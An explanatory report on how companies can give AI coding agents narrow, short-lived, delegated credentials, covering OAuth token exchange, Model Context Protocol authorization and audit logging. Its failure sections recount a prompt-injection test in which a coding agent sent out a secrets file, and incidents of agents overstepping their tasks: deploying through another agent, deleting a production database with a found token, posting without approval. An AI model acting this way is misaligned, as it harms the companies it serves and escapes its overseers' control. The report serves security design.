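# Scoped, short-lived credentials for AI coding agents in companies

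## How developers get access, and what changes when an agent does the work

A coding agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out steps of software work, such as editing files, running commands and calling tools. Companies use these agents to fix bugs, search logs and write new features. To do this, an agent has to read material that outsiders may not see: private repositories (the stores that hold a company's source code and its history), logs from servers and build systems, and sometimes a customer database. Someone has to decide how much of this the agent can reach, and for how long. Most companies settled that question for their human developers years ago, and the quickest way to set up an agent is to give it the same access on the same terms.

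A hypothetical company has 50 repositories, a store of build logs, a staging database for trying out changes on test data, and a production database with real customer records. The build, the automatic process that turns source code into a working program, stops with an error, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix it. The repair takes 40 minutes and requires access to only the build logs and one repository.

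### The basic terms

Before a person can use a company's systems, authentication establishes who they are and authorization establishes what they may do. NIST, the US standards institute, defines authentication as verifying the identity of "a user, process, or device", which covers programs as well as people. Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is whatever holds the permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder call it the unit of accountability because, if someone deletes everything in a database table, the company can use the log to trace the deletion to a principal.

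The two checks can fail independently. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out in its review of 89 sources.

A credential is data that proves a right of access, such as a password, key, token or certificate. Many of the credentials that developers handle are bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) is the internet standard for using these tokens with OAuth, a protocol that lets an application act on someone's account without knowing their password. It defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A stolen copy therefore works as well as the original, and the server cannot tell the two apart.

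A bearer token works only within its scope (the operations and resources it covers) and its lifetime. Under the standard, a server returns an "invalid token" error if the token has expired, and an "insufficient scope" error if the token is unexpired but doesn't cover the request.

Setting permissions person by person quickly becomes hard to manage, so companies group them into roles. A role is a named set of permissions for everyone who does a certain job, and the method is usually called role-based access control. NIST traces the formal model to a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn. A 1995 NIST bulletin, *An Introduction to Role-Based Access Control*, gives the example of a bank where a teller and an accounting supervisor both read and write the same fields of a savings file. The teller can enter deposits but not correct them, while the supervisor can make corrections but not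 enter deposits. Roles can therefore allow people different operations on the same data.

The bulletin also sets out the principle of least privilege, under which a person or program should hold only the permissions its work needs. According to the bulletin, tailoring access this way is often hard or costly, and people in a job category may end up with more than they need. This is partly because roles are defined by job, and a job covers many tasks. A developer who will touch 30 repositories over a year typically has access to all 30 on a day that calls for one.

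### A developer's ordinary access

Any access arrangement has five parts: whose identity the work runs under, what the access covers, how long it lasts, where the credential is kept and who approved the access. For human developers, these are fairly standard, though details vary by company.

Developers identify themselves through single sign-on. They log in once to a central service, the identity provider, which checks a password and usually a second proof, such as a code from a phone. The identity provider then confirms the developer's identity to each application. NIST's *Glossary* calls the confirming message an "assertion" and the whole arrangement "federation". The applications never handle the password, and each one records the employee by name. Automated builds cannot log in this way because they may run when nobody is present, so companies give them service accounts, which are identities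 that belong to a program rather than a person.

Developers get the access that comes with their role, and they commonly also create personal access tokens, long strings that let a tool act in their name on, for example, the site that hosts the company's code. They need these tokens because command-line tools and scripts cannot click through a login page. Many such sites let the developer limit a token to a few repositories or to reading only. To do that, the developer has to think about what the tool will need, and a broad token saves them from having to create another one later.

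A sign-on session may end the same day, while a personal access token can last for months and a role generally lasts until someone removes it. Permission that stays in force whether or not anyone is using it is called standing access. A credential's lifetime matters if it is stolen. NIST distinguishes secrets that an attacker can use only for a limited time from secrets that allow impersonation until someone manually resets them.

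Companies that issue short-lived credentials to coding agents are extending a practice much older than the agents. In their 2012 standard, Jones and Hardt advised services that issue bearer tokens to make them last an hour or less and to restrict each one to its intended recipients. Cloud providers similarly let a program take on a role for a limited session and receive temporary keys.

Developers' laptops store many of the credentials they use. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists named profiles and environment variables among the usual places for credentials to its own services. A named profile is a block of settings, which can also specify a helper program that fetches short-lived credentials. Environment variables are values that the operating system passes to programs started from the same terminal. Tokens for other services are often stored in configuration files. Any program the developer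 starts can usually read all of these. Credentials for builds are usually kept in the build system's secret store instead.

A manager or system owner usually approves a developer's role once, when the developer joins the team, and the company periodically reviews whether they still need it. Between reviews, nobody else decides whether the developer should open the production database on a given afternoon. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" to mean a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which gives a person the chance to judge whether the access is needed. A company with broad roles and long-lived tokens has few prescripts, so it relies on the judgment of the developer, who knows which database is the production one and would have to explain deleting it.

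### What the agent inherits

When the developer in the example starts a coding agent on their laptop, the agent usually gets no account of its own. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can* that it "runs as you". AWS reports that developers often give their agents cloud access through their own administrator credentials, roles shared by a whole team, or even production roles. Agents that run in the cloud can also have broad access. OpenAI's Codex, for example, can connect from the cloud to a company's private network, or "tailnet", through Tailscale. Heaton quotes Tailscale as saying that "By default, Codex could reach nearly everything in your tailnet."

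Suppose the developer has been with the company for some years and takes turns on call. Their role covers all 50 repositories, the build logs and both databases, and their laptop holds a token valid for 90 days.

| | What the agent inherits | What the repair needs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The developer's own | A record of who did what |
| Scope | 50 repositories, the build logs, two databases | One repository, the build logs |
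| Lifetime | Up to 90 days | 40 minutes |
| Where the credential is kept | On the laptop, where the agent can read it | Anywhere, provided the agent's requests succeed |
| Approval | A manager's decision, years old | The developer's request this morning |

The gap in lifetime is the easiest to quantify. The token lasts 90 days and the work takes 40 minutes, so the token lasts 3,240 times as long as the work.

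An agent can use this access in two ways. It can run commands in a shell, the text interface developers use to start programs, and those commands pick up the developer's credentials as if the developer had typed them. Or it can use a tool server, a program that offers a fixed list of operations on some system and carries them out on request. Most tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Before MCP, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source required its own custom connection.

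The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes how a program such as a coding agent opens a separate connection to each server and requests a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a plain-language description and a specification of the inputs. The application passes these to the language model, which picks a tool and fills in the inputs, and the server runs the tool. A server for a database might offer a tool that runs queries, along with a description of the tables. The server needs credentials for that database, whichever agent calls the tool.

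Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) puts downloads of the protocol's software kits at more than 400 million a month, four times the figure at the start of the year. It also describes a feature for large companies that lets an administrator authorize a connection once, after which employees inherit access through their existing groups at the identity provider. This is convenient, and it also means that groups created for people now help determine what agents can reach.

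### What an agent does differently

AWS argues that broad developer roles were tolerable because human judgment served as a safeguard, which is missing when an agent inherits the same role. It recommends designing on the assumption that an agent could use any permission it holds, but gives no figures on how often agents misuse their permissions.

Many conventional service accounts already have permissions that are too broad. But the program using such an account is stable and works with a known set of resources, so an engineer can read the code, list the calls it makes and grant exactly the permissions those calls need. This method doesn't work for an agent, because the code shows which tools are available but not which ones the model will call. Surapani and colleagues add that the list of possible actions can grow without any change to the agent's code, when a tool server adds a tool or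 rewrites a description.

Agents also read text that strangers wrote, and may act on it. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider puts instructions in material an agent reads so that the agent will follow them. In the example, those instructions could be in the failing build's log, because build logs contain whatever the build's components print, and many of those components come from outside the company. Heaton recounts a test by the security firm Adversa AI, in which GitHub's command-line agent read a web page with scrambled instructions hidden in it. The contents of a file of the kind that often holds production passwords reached the attacker's server 28 seconds later. The agent was running in a mode that does not stop for confirmation, and the result depended on which language model it used. One model carried out the attack in half the attempts, and two others refused. The test shows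 that the attack is possible, but not how common it is in practice.

Forbidding agents to take instructions from what they read would also severely limit them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) point out in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that such instructions can be useful. An agent summarizing one issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and tasks) may find that the issue depends on another and sensibly read that too. A tool's documentation is meant to change how an agent behaves. The paper distinguishes helpful adjustments from attacks by where the new instruction came from and how far it shifts the task.

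Older software, such as web browsers and programming editors, had a version of this problem because it also loads third-party code. Browsers track which site each script came from and isolate it accordingly. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that agents have no dependable equivalent, because it is hard to tell where an instruction came from once it is in the model's input text.

Speed is the least new of the differences. According to AWS, an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds, but so can a short script, and careless scripts were deleting the wrong files long before language models existed. A person writing a script chooses the calls in advance and can check them before running it, whereas an agent chooses them as it works. Any check would have to happen during the run, and 28 seconds gives a person little time to notice a problem.

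Using an agent has one advantage for the company, because the agent receives its task as text and software can inspect that text before granting any access. A developer's plan for the morning is mostly in their head, which is one reason companies give people roles that cover everything they might do. Christodorescu and colleagues use the example instruction "comment on GitLab issue 745 that we're done" (GitLab is a service that hosts code). The least-privilege policy for this instruction lets the agent open issue 745 and write in its comment box, but use nothing else in GitLab or in the user's browser session. Nobody could have written that policy in advance, because it depends on the request.

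Most requests are less specific. "Repair the failing build" does not name a repository. Software could find the right one by looking up which build failed, but the fault might be in a second repository that the first depends on, and nobody would know this until the agent had read some of the logs. Follow-up requests can also change which permissions the agent needs. If the user next asks for a summary of issue 745, the agent needs to read the issue but no longer needs to write to it. By then it may also have read text from outsiders, which could distort any attempt to work out the new permissions from the conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues note that wiping the agent's working memory between tasks would be secure but would discard what it had learned. They leave open the problem of adjusting permissions safely as the work proceeds.

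## The failures that limited access is meant to contain

The agent repairing the build has a developer's access to 50 repositories, the build logs and two databases, but it needs only one repository and the logs. The extra access usually does no harm, because the agent never uses it. How much harm it can do depends on how the agent, or something around it, fails.

### Five kinds of failure

The simplest failure is a destructive mistake that the agent has permission to make. For example, an agent assigned to repair a build might conclude that the staging database is corrupt and delete its tables, when the fault was one line of configuration. No outsider is involved, and the database correctly allows the deletion because the agent has permission to delete tables.

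An attacker who hijacks an agent through prompt injection gains control of the agent's access. This changes how a company should judge a permission the agent rarely uses, because an attacker will look for that permission, while an agent making mistakes will rarely use it by accident.

Theft or leakage of a credential differs from both because the agent doesn't have to do anything further. Anyone with a copy of a bearer token can use it from their own machine, even hours after the agent has finished. Heaton describes a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that got into more than 400 packages on npm, a public collection of JavaScript code. Once on a developer's machine, the worm looks for cloud keys and deployment secrets to steal, and it restarts each time the developer opens a project or an AI coding session.

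Credentials can also leak when nobody is trying to steal them. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It collected all the computer's environment variables instead and leaked live passwords. Descope's *AI Agent Credential Management Best Practices* cites a count by the security company GitGuardian, which found nearly 29 million new passwords, keys and tokens in code published on GitHub in 2025. Code changes made with AI help leaked them at about twice the base rate. The AI tools did not necessarily cause the extra leaks, since the people who use them may also be less experienced or in more of a hurry.

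An agent can also exceed its task by doing something that neither its user nor an attacker asked for, usually to achieve the goal it was working toward. Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* describes an Anthropic agent that had no permission to deploy code and asked another agent to do it. Descope reports that an agent at the company PocketOS deleted a production database with a token it had found in an unrelated file.

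The line between exceeding a task and making a mistake is blurry. Deleting the staging tables is a mistake if the repair covered that database, and exceeds the task if it didn't. The distinction is still useful in practice because a company can withhold permissions outside the task without hindering the work, whereas some mistakes use the same permissions that the work requires.

The last kind of failure happens when a shared tool server handles one user's request with another's authority. Suppose the company in the example runs one tool server for its databases, and the server logs in with a service account that can read every table. One developer is cleared for customer records and another only for the staging database, and both of their agents connect to the server. If the server checks only that a request comes from inside the company, the second developer's agent can get customer records,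 because the database allows whatever the service account is permitted to read.

Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy because someone who lacks authority gets it to use its own. This can happen without bad intentions, and the damage is hard to trace. Descope, which sells identity software, points out that the log of a shared service account doesn't show which agent acted or which user sent it. A company also can't cut off one misbehaving agent without cutting off every other agent on the account.

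Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) compiled a list of hazards from government guidance, industry lists and academic papers, and it includes this uncertainty about "on whose authority" an agent acted. They give no example of an incident, so the concern rests more on how such servers work than on a record of harm.

### The AWS disruption of December 2025

AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, was interrupted in one mainland China region in mid-December 2025. The interruption reportedly lasted about 13 hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*. The Financial Times linked it to Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent. The newspaper reported that Kiro had decided to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* says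 the newspaper relied on four unnamed people. One of them said the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention" and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejects this account. It attributes what it calls a brief interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It says the cause was a misconfigured role and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with a person typing commands. It adds that the event affected one service in one of 39 regions, that no customers inquired about it, and that a second event reported by the newspaper never happened. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that a spokesperson also said Kiro asks for authorization before taking any action unless users configure it otherwise.

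Amazon and the newspaper agree that AI tools were involved, but Amazon disputes that the agent was to blame. CRN reports that Amazon called the tools' involvement a coincidence. Outsiders can't settle the matter because Amazon has a product to defend, the newspaper's sources are anonymous, and Amazon never published its internal report on the cause.

Amazon's version, though, is if anything the stronger argument for tight permissions. If the role would have let any tool or person cause the same outage, the company can fix the role without waiting for a more careful agent.

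A better role may not have been enough. Neither account identifies the permission that Kiro should not have had. An agent repairing an environment may well need to delete parts of it, so a correctly configured role might have allowed the same command. The one new safeguard Amazon names is mandatory peer review for production access. This requires a second person's judgment, much like the "prescript" Saltzer and Schroeder described, and it can help even when the permission is legitimate.

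### Copilot CLI and the secrets file

In an Adversa AI test reported in October 2026, GitHub Copilot CLI sent out a secrets file. Heaton writes that nothing on the screen showed that a file had left the machine. The outcome depended on the language model, but a developer who leaves model selection on automatic "does not choose, and does not see" which one is running.

The model that complied in half the attempts would stop far fewer than half of attackers, because they can try again. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries three times has an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of succeeding at least once. The true compliance rate may not be 50%, since Heaton doesn't say how many attempts that figure is based on.

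GitHub declined to treat the finding as a vulnerability, reasoning that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. This has some merit, since command-line programs normally run with their user's permissions and nobody calls that a flaw. But reading bug reports, documentation and other people's packages is a large part of what developers want a coding agent for. A company that kept its agents away from all untrusted content could not use them for much of this work.

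GitHub takes on more responsibility for its cloud agent, which works in an environment limited to one repository. In the terms of its bug-bounty program, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, GitHub asks for evidence that the agent reached something outside its assigned repository. When an agent runs on a laptop, the developer or the company has to build such a boundary. Changing suppliers may not help much. In September 2026, The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* reported on a weakness that researchers had found in four companies' coding agents.

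In the test, the attacker hijacked the agent and used it to steal credentials. The agent didn't have to log in anywhere, because it could read the same secrets file as the developer. The potential harm from there depended on which credentials the file contained. Staging database keys that expired within the hour would have been a nuisance, while a permanent production password could lead to the loss of the company's customer records. Even restricting the agent to the repository would not have prevented the theft if the secrets file was in the project folder, as it is in many projects.

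Network limits instead restrict how data can leave. Anthropic's developers code on remote virtual machines, where agents can send data only to approved addresses. An injected instruction could still get an agent to read a file there, but Clinton says the agent could send it out only through a small set of monitored services.

### Wrong advice at Meta

In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyze a colleague's technical question on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal messages and an incident report seen by The Information. The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), reported that only the engineer was supposed to see the reply.

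The answer was wrong, and an employee who acted on it changed access settings. For nearly two hours, engineers could reach company and user data they were not authorized to see. Meta classed the incident as Sev 1, its second-highest severity level, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited the access, according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*. An employee said that other security issues had contributed to the severity, according to Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026).

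Meta's spokesperson said in a statement reproduced by Futurism that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the employee knew the answer came from a bot and could have avoided the incident by checking further. This leaves out the agent's unapproved post, which was an action beyond its task. Descope emphasizes that the agent had permission to post and that no step required anyone's consent before it published the reply.

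If the agent had lacked permission to post, only the engineer would have received its reply and might have spotted the error. The engineer might just as easily have passed the reply on, and The Verge could not establish whether that had been the plan. A person who had permission to change the settings made the change. An agent with no credentials could have given the same bad advice in a chat window, with the same result. Limiting an agent's credentials can't prevent that kind of harm, but better advice and a second check on risky changes might.

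### The argument for limited access

The case for narrow, short-lived credentials is seldom laid out in full. It has five premises:

- P1: The agent can act only through access that the company issued to it.
- P2: What the company issues is close to what the task needs.
- P3: Access ends before anyone can misuse it.
- P4: Nobody can take the credential away and use it elsewhere.
- P5: Every action traces to someone who answers for it and can stop it.

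If all five premises hold, the damage a failing agent can do is limited to what someone could do with the permissions the task needs, from inside the agent's own session, before the session ends or a person steps in.

Much of this matches current expert advice. Bengio and colleagues recommend limiting an agent's capabilities to the minimum for its current task and adjusting them as the task changes. They want credentials to be "time-limited, and non-transferable by the agent", and want to know which agent did what, on whose behalf and with what authorization. They also call for ways to stop an agent that the agent cannot circumvent. Their report on agents draws on researchers, AI developers and government bodies from several countries, but it describes its findings as exploratory, and agreement among experts doesn't prove that the measures work.

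Each premise bears mainly on one or two of the failures.

| Premise | Failure it mainly addresses | What it prevents if true |
|---|---|---|
| P1: only issued access | An agent exceeding its task | The agent gets around a refusal by using access from somewhere else |
| P2: close fit to the task | Destructive mistakes and hijacking | Harm through permissions that the task never needed |
| P3: access ends in time | Theft or leakage | Someone uses an old copy of a credential |
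| P4: no use elsewhere | Theft or leakage | Someone uses a fresh copy from another machine |
| P5: a traceable, accountable person | A shared tool server using the wrong authority | Requests with no known user behind them, and failures that nobody can halt |

The record-keeping in P5 can help prevent failures as well as investigate them afterwards. A tool server that has to record the user behind each request must first identify that user, and it can then check what that user may see. In the database example, this check would stop the second developer's agent from getting the customer records. Being able to stop an agent also matters for the other failures, provided that someone notices them in time.

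The premises also depend on one another. Suppose a company issues an agent a token that works only for one repository, for 40 minutes and on one machine. This token satisfies P2, P3 and P4. But if the agent can also read a permanent administrator key in the developer's home folder, P1 is false, and the token's limits do little to restrict what the agent can do.

### Why "bounded" need not mean "small"

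Limiting an agent's access caps the damage it can do, but the cap depends on the task. An agent that deletes customer records once the legal retention period ends must have permission to delete them, so even a credential scoped as tightly as the task allows would let it delete the wrong ones.

The number of resources an agent can access is a poor guide to how much damage it could do. Cutting the build agent's access from 50 repositories to one doesn't necessarily prevent 98% of the possible damage, because the remaining repository might contain the payment system. Careless scripts sometimes print passwords in build logs, so even an agent that can only read those logs could leak a valuable password.

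Time limits have a similar weakness when the failure happens during the session. The Adversa attack took 28 seconds, so it could finish well before a 40-minute session ends. Expiry is much more effective against someone who obtains the token a week later.

Limiting the damage an agent can do is useful even when the limit is high, because the company can work out the worst case before anything goes wrong. Clinton describes an Anthropic agent that investigates alerts with three permissions: it can write new documents, post in company channels and read production logs. A security team can consider the worst use of each permission on such a short list. It might find that the agent could post confidential log entries in a channel with too many readers, and then decide whether to accept that risk or restrict the channels. Nobody could check a developer's full access to 50 repositories and two databases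 this way.

Limiting access also doesn't require the company to predict how the language model will behave. Expected loss is the probability of a failure multiplied by its cost. A model that resists injected instructions lowers the probability, while narrower access lowers the cost. If a company cuts the cost of a successful hijacking from $10 million to $100,000, its expected loss from hijacking falls a hundredfold, even if its agents are hijacked just as often. Clinton likewise advises setting boundaries on a model's access and actions rather than on its instructions or beliefs about what it can do.

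However, a coding agent mainly produces code that will run somewhere else. Once a company accepts and deploys a change, the code runs with the production service's permissions, which may be far wider than any the agent held. Clinton puts malicious changes introduced by a compromised or hijacked agent first among the threats that Anthropic designs against. An agent confined to one repository for 40 minutes has enough access to write such a change, and the company then depends on human or automated review to catch it.

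## Whose identity the agent acts under

Premise P5 in the argument for limited access is that every action traces to someone who answers for it and can stop it. An agent that repairs the build with the developer's own token doesn't meet this condition. The log store and the repository record the developer's name, so nobody reading them later can tell which requests the developer typed and which the agent chose. The other premises depend on this one to some extent, because a company can hardly give the agent narrower or shorter-lived access than the developer if its systems can't tell them apart.

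### Three arrangements

An agent can use a person's own credential, as in the example. It can have a service account, which belongs to the agent, not to a person. Or it can act on a named person's behalf under a delegated identity, with a credential that records both the agent and the person.

| | Who answers for the agent's actions | What the log shows | How the company withdraws access |
|---|---|---|---|
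| Person's own credential | The person | The person | Revoke the person's token, which also cuts off anything else that uses it |
| Service account | The team that runs the agent | The agent's account | Disable the account for everyone the agent serves |
| Delegated identity | The person, the team that runs the agent, or both, depending on company rules | The person and the agent | End this agent's right to act for this person and leave both accounts working |

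*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) distinguishes impersonation from delegation. A program that impersonates a person is "indistinguishable" from them within the rights it has received, while a delegate keeps its own identity and openly acts on someone else's behalf. By this definition the build agent impersonates the developer, though nobody at the company chose this and it resulted from running the agent on the developer's laptop.

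Service accounts vary widely in scope. The shared account in the earlier database example could read every table for every caller. *Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a much narrower account that does exactly one job for the business, such as sorting incoming tickets, and has no human identity attached.

### How token exchange works

Token exchange is a standard way to create a delegated identity. A program trades one token for another at the issuer, the trusted service that grants, narrows and revokes credentials. For the build repair, it could go like this:

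1. The developer signs in, and the agent's application receives a token that identifies the developer.
2. The application sends this to the issuer as the "subject token", which identifies the person it is asking for. It adds the agent's own token as the "actor token".
3. The application names the recipient, which is the build-log store, and the scope it wants, which is reading.
4. The issuer checks both tokens and applies the company's policy. The developer's token may contain a "may act" field naming a party that can represent the developer.
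5. The issuer returns a new token.
6. The agent presents the new token to the log store, which checks that the token names it as the recipient.

The new token would contain fields like these:

| Field | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Subject (`sub`) | The developer | Whose behalf the agent acts on |
| Actor (`act`) | The build-repair agent | Who is making the request |
| Audience (`aud`) | The build-log store | The only system that should accept the token |
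| Scope (`scope`) | Read | What the token permits there |
| Expiry (`exp`) | Ten minutes from now | When the token stops working |

If someone steals this token, the repository should reject it, because the token lists only the log store as a recipient. A request can list several recipients, but then every scope applies to each of them. An agent that requests read and write scopes for both the log store and the repository is requesting four permissions, including one that would let it alter the logs. Using a separate exchange for each service avoids this.

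The standard requires only the subject token, and without an actor token the result is impersonation again. Even when the application sends both, whether the new token names both parties depends on the issuer's policy. Jones and colleagues warn that if the issuer doesn't require applications to prove their own identity, anyone who steals the developer's token can exchange it for other tokens.

Revoking a developer's original token doesn't automatically cancel the tokens issued to an agent in exchange for it, because the exchange is a one-time event. The company can shut down the agent's program, but a copied token keeps working until it expires or the system that accepts it is notified of the revocation. In *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026) propose sending these notifications through an existing standard and would require receiving systems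 to enforce a revocation "without undue delay".

### How the Model Context Protocol identifies a caller

The current version of the Model Context Protocol, dated July 28, 2026, applies OAuth to remote tool servers. If the company puts its build logs behind one, then under the protocol's *Authorization* (2026) the agent's application first sends a request with no token. The server refuses it, points to information about the token issuer it trusts, and usually lists the scopes the request needs.

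The application then opens the issuer's page in the developer's browser and names the log server as the intended recipient. If the developer approves, the browser returns a code to the application. The application exchanges this code for an access token, and must also supply a secret showing that it started the process, so a thief can't use the code alone. It then attaches the token to every request.

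The log server must reject any token not issued for it. If it needs data from another system, it must get a separate token for that system, because the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it from passing on the one it received.

This flow identifies a person and an application, but not the individual agent. An application can use a web address as its ID, so every copy of a coding tool may have the same ID. Telling two sessions apart would then require additional records.

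Authorization is also optional under the protocol. For servers that run on the developer's machine and exchange messages directly with the application, the specification advises taking credentials from the environment. A local tool server would then use whatever credentials are on the laptop, and the log would again contain only the developer's name.

Large companies with hundreds of employees don't want every employee to approve each server. The Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* has the identity provider make that decision. The developer signs in to the agent's application once, and the application keeps the proof of identity. When the agent needs the log server, the application asks the identity provider to exchange that proof for a grant. The identity provider checks the developer's groups and roles against the company's policy and issues or refuses the grant.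 If it issues the grant, the application takes it to the log server's own issuer and receives an access token, without the developer seeing another approval page.

This feature became stable on June 18, 2026, according to the developer post *EMA Readiness*. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, and Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's VS Code were the first applications. It gives a security team one place to see and withdraw access. The protocol's documentation describes revocation as immediate across all applications. That is plausible for new tokens, but an access token already in use could keep working after revocation unless the server checks with the token's issuer or is notified.

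The policy check mainly concerns the employee. If a developer's groups have access to the production database, an agent acting for that developer could get access through them. The company has to limit the agent separately, for example by restricting the scopes in the grant.

### Why both sets of rights should count

Kasselman and colleagues require any system that receives a delegated token to use both the person's identifier and the agent's when deciding whether to allow a request. The simplest way to do this is to allow a request only if the person and the agent are both permitted to make it.

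Suppose the company lets its build-repair agent read build logs and change any of the 50 repositories, but doesn't let it access the databases. The senior developer from the example has access to everything. A new colleague has access to five repositories, the build logs and the staging database.

| Whose rights count | Agent working for the senior developer | Agent working for the new colleague |
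|---|---|---|
| The person's | 50 repositories, logs, both databases | 5 repositories, logs, staging database |
| The agent's | 50 repositories, logs | 50 repositories, logs |
| Both | 50 repositories, logs | 5 repositories, logs |

If access depends only on the person's rights, a hijacked agent working for the senior developer can reach the customer records. If it depends only on the agent's rights, the new colleague can use the agent to read 45 repositories that they can't open themselves. More generally, Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may ask for something the operator prohibits, and that an operator may offer tools that a particular user has no right to use.

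The intersection is still only a ceiling. The repair needs one repository, and the senior developer's agent can change 50.

Sometimes a company wants an agent to do what the person asking cannot. The new colleague might need to know why last night's release failed, when the answer is in production logs that only the operations team may read. An agent with its own service account could read the logs and explain the fault without showing the colleague the rest of the logs. This is a reasonable use of a service account, but someone then has to decide what the agent may tell each person, because the log store's permissions no longer control that.

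### How a shared server becomes a confused deputy

In the earlier database example, the tool server logs in with a shared service account, so the database can't identify who made the original request. The tool server has to do all the permission checks, and a single missed check makes it a confused deputy.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* prohibits one obvious fix, "token passthrough", in which the tool server forwards the user's token to the database. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it at the others. The database's logs may also show a request as coming from somewhere other than the server that sent it.

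Token exchange is the better fix. The tool server trades the token it received for a new one that works only at the database, with the colleague as subject and the server as actor. The database can then itself refuse access to the customer records. But the database must be able to read such tokens, and many older systems can't. For those systems, the tool server has to keep doing the check, and the company should treat the server's code as part of its access control.

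The protocol's security guide also describes an attack that turns a tool server into a deputy for an attacker. The server uses the same application ID for everyone when it connects to an outside service, such as a file-storage company. When a user first approves the connection, the outside service records the approval in a cookie in the user's browser. The attacker registers their own application with the tool server and sends the user a link. When the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips its approval page, and the tool server's authorization code goes to the attacker. The attacker can then use the outside service as that user.

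To prevent this, the tool server must get the user's consent for each new application before it contacts the outside service. The attack also needs a server that lets unknown applications register themselves. The July 2026 version discourages self-registration but keeps it for compatibility.

### What a log needs, and how far the standards have come

Kasselman and colleagues say an audit record must contain at least the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource, the requested action, the decision, the time and an identifier that links related events. A log would not identify the agent if it used the developer's own token, or the person if the agent used a shared service account. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, find that existing audit systems often record isolated events without consistently showing who delegated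 what.

Clinton writes that Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, can send a company's monitoring system a record of every tool call along with the user's identity. As of July 2026, however, Cowork's activity did not appear in Anthropic's formal audit logs. Administrators can disable all of Cowork's connections at once, including those in active sessions, or withdraw access from particular groups.

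Such switches help only if someone notices a problem quickly. Clinton cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organizations took an average of 67 days to contain an incident caused by an insider. That figure predates widespread experience with agents and doesn't measure them, but it suggests that traceable records alone don't lead to a fast response.

The standards for agent identity are unfinished. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues reuses existing protocols and proposes no new ones. A working group of the IETF, the body that publishes internet standards, has adopted it, and a successor draft had replaced it by September 2026. Adoption means the group is working on the text but has not yet approved it. McGuinness (2026) argues in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications still don't define a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds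 of token. The enterprise sign-in feature also builds on an IETF draft.

NIST is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, its cybersecurity center, the NCCoE, asked in a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which also mentions a planned demonstration project. The center is still collecting comments, but NIST has begun discussing the responses in public. It considers many of the weaknesses they raise to be decades-old identity management problems.

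### The dispute over delegated identity

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, would have agents use either single-purpose service accounts or the credentials of an employee who is at the keyboard. That employee answers for the agent as for anything else done with their credentials. Clinton argues that between these two cases, when an agent uses an employee's delegated identity in places the employee isn't monitoring, accountability becomes ambiguous and incidents become hard to explain.

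Microsoft recommends a dedicated identity for each agent. South, Marro and colleagues argue in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) for credentials that prove a particular person authorized a particular agent. These positions are complementary, since a token can't name an agent as the actor until the agent has an identity. Kasselman and colleagues combine them by giving every agent exactly one identifier and naming the user alongside it. The disagreement is with Clinton, over whether naming both the user and the agent makes anyone accountable.

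Suppose the developer starts the repair at six in the evening and goes home. At two in the morning the agent, still acting for the developer, rewrites a shared configuration file and breaks three other builds. A delegated token clearly records that the agent was acting for the developer, but Clinton is right that it doesn't settle whether the developer, who asked for one repair, or the team that runs the agent should answer for the broken builds, and no other token format would settle it either.

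Using the developer's own credential or a service account wouldn't solve this problem either. With the developer's own credential, the developer would have been just as absent and the log would have been worse. A service account at least doesn't imply that the developer was supervising, but the log might not show who asked for the work. Under any of the three arrangements, the company needs a rule about who is responsible for unattended runs, and the rule will be easier to apply if the log names both the developer and the agent.

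Anthropic's own products also don't fit neatly at either end. Clinton places Claude Cowork at the human end, but it increasingly runs in the cloud, where the employee may not be watching. He places Claude Tag at the service-account end, but whole teams use it in shared chat channels. If people in a channel have different clearances, someone has to decide whose clearance applies.

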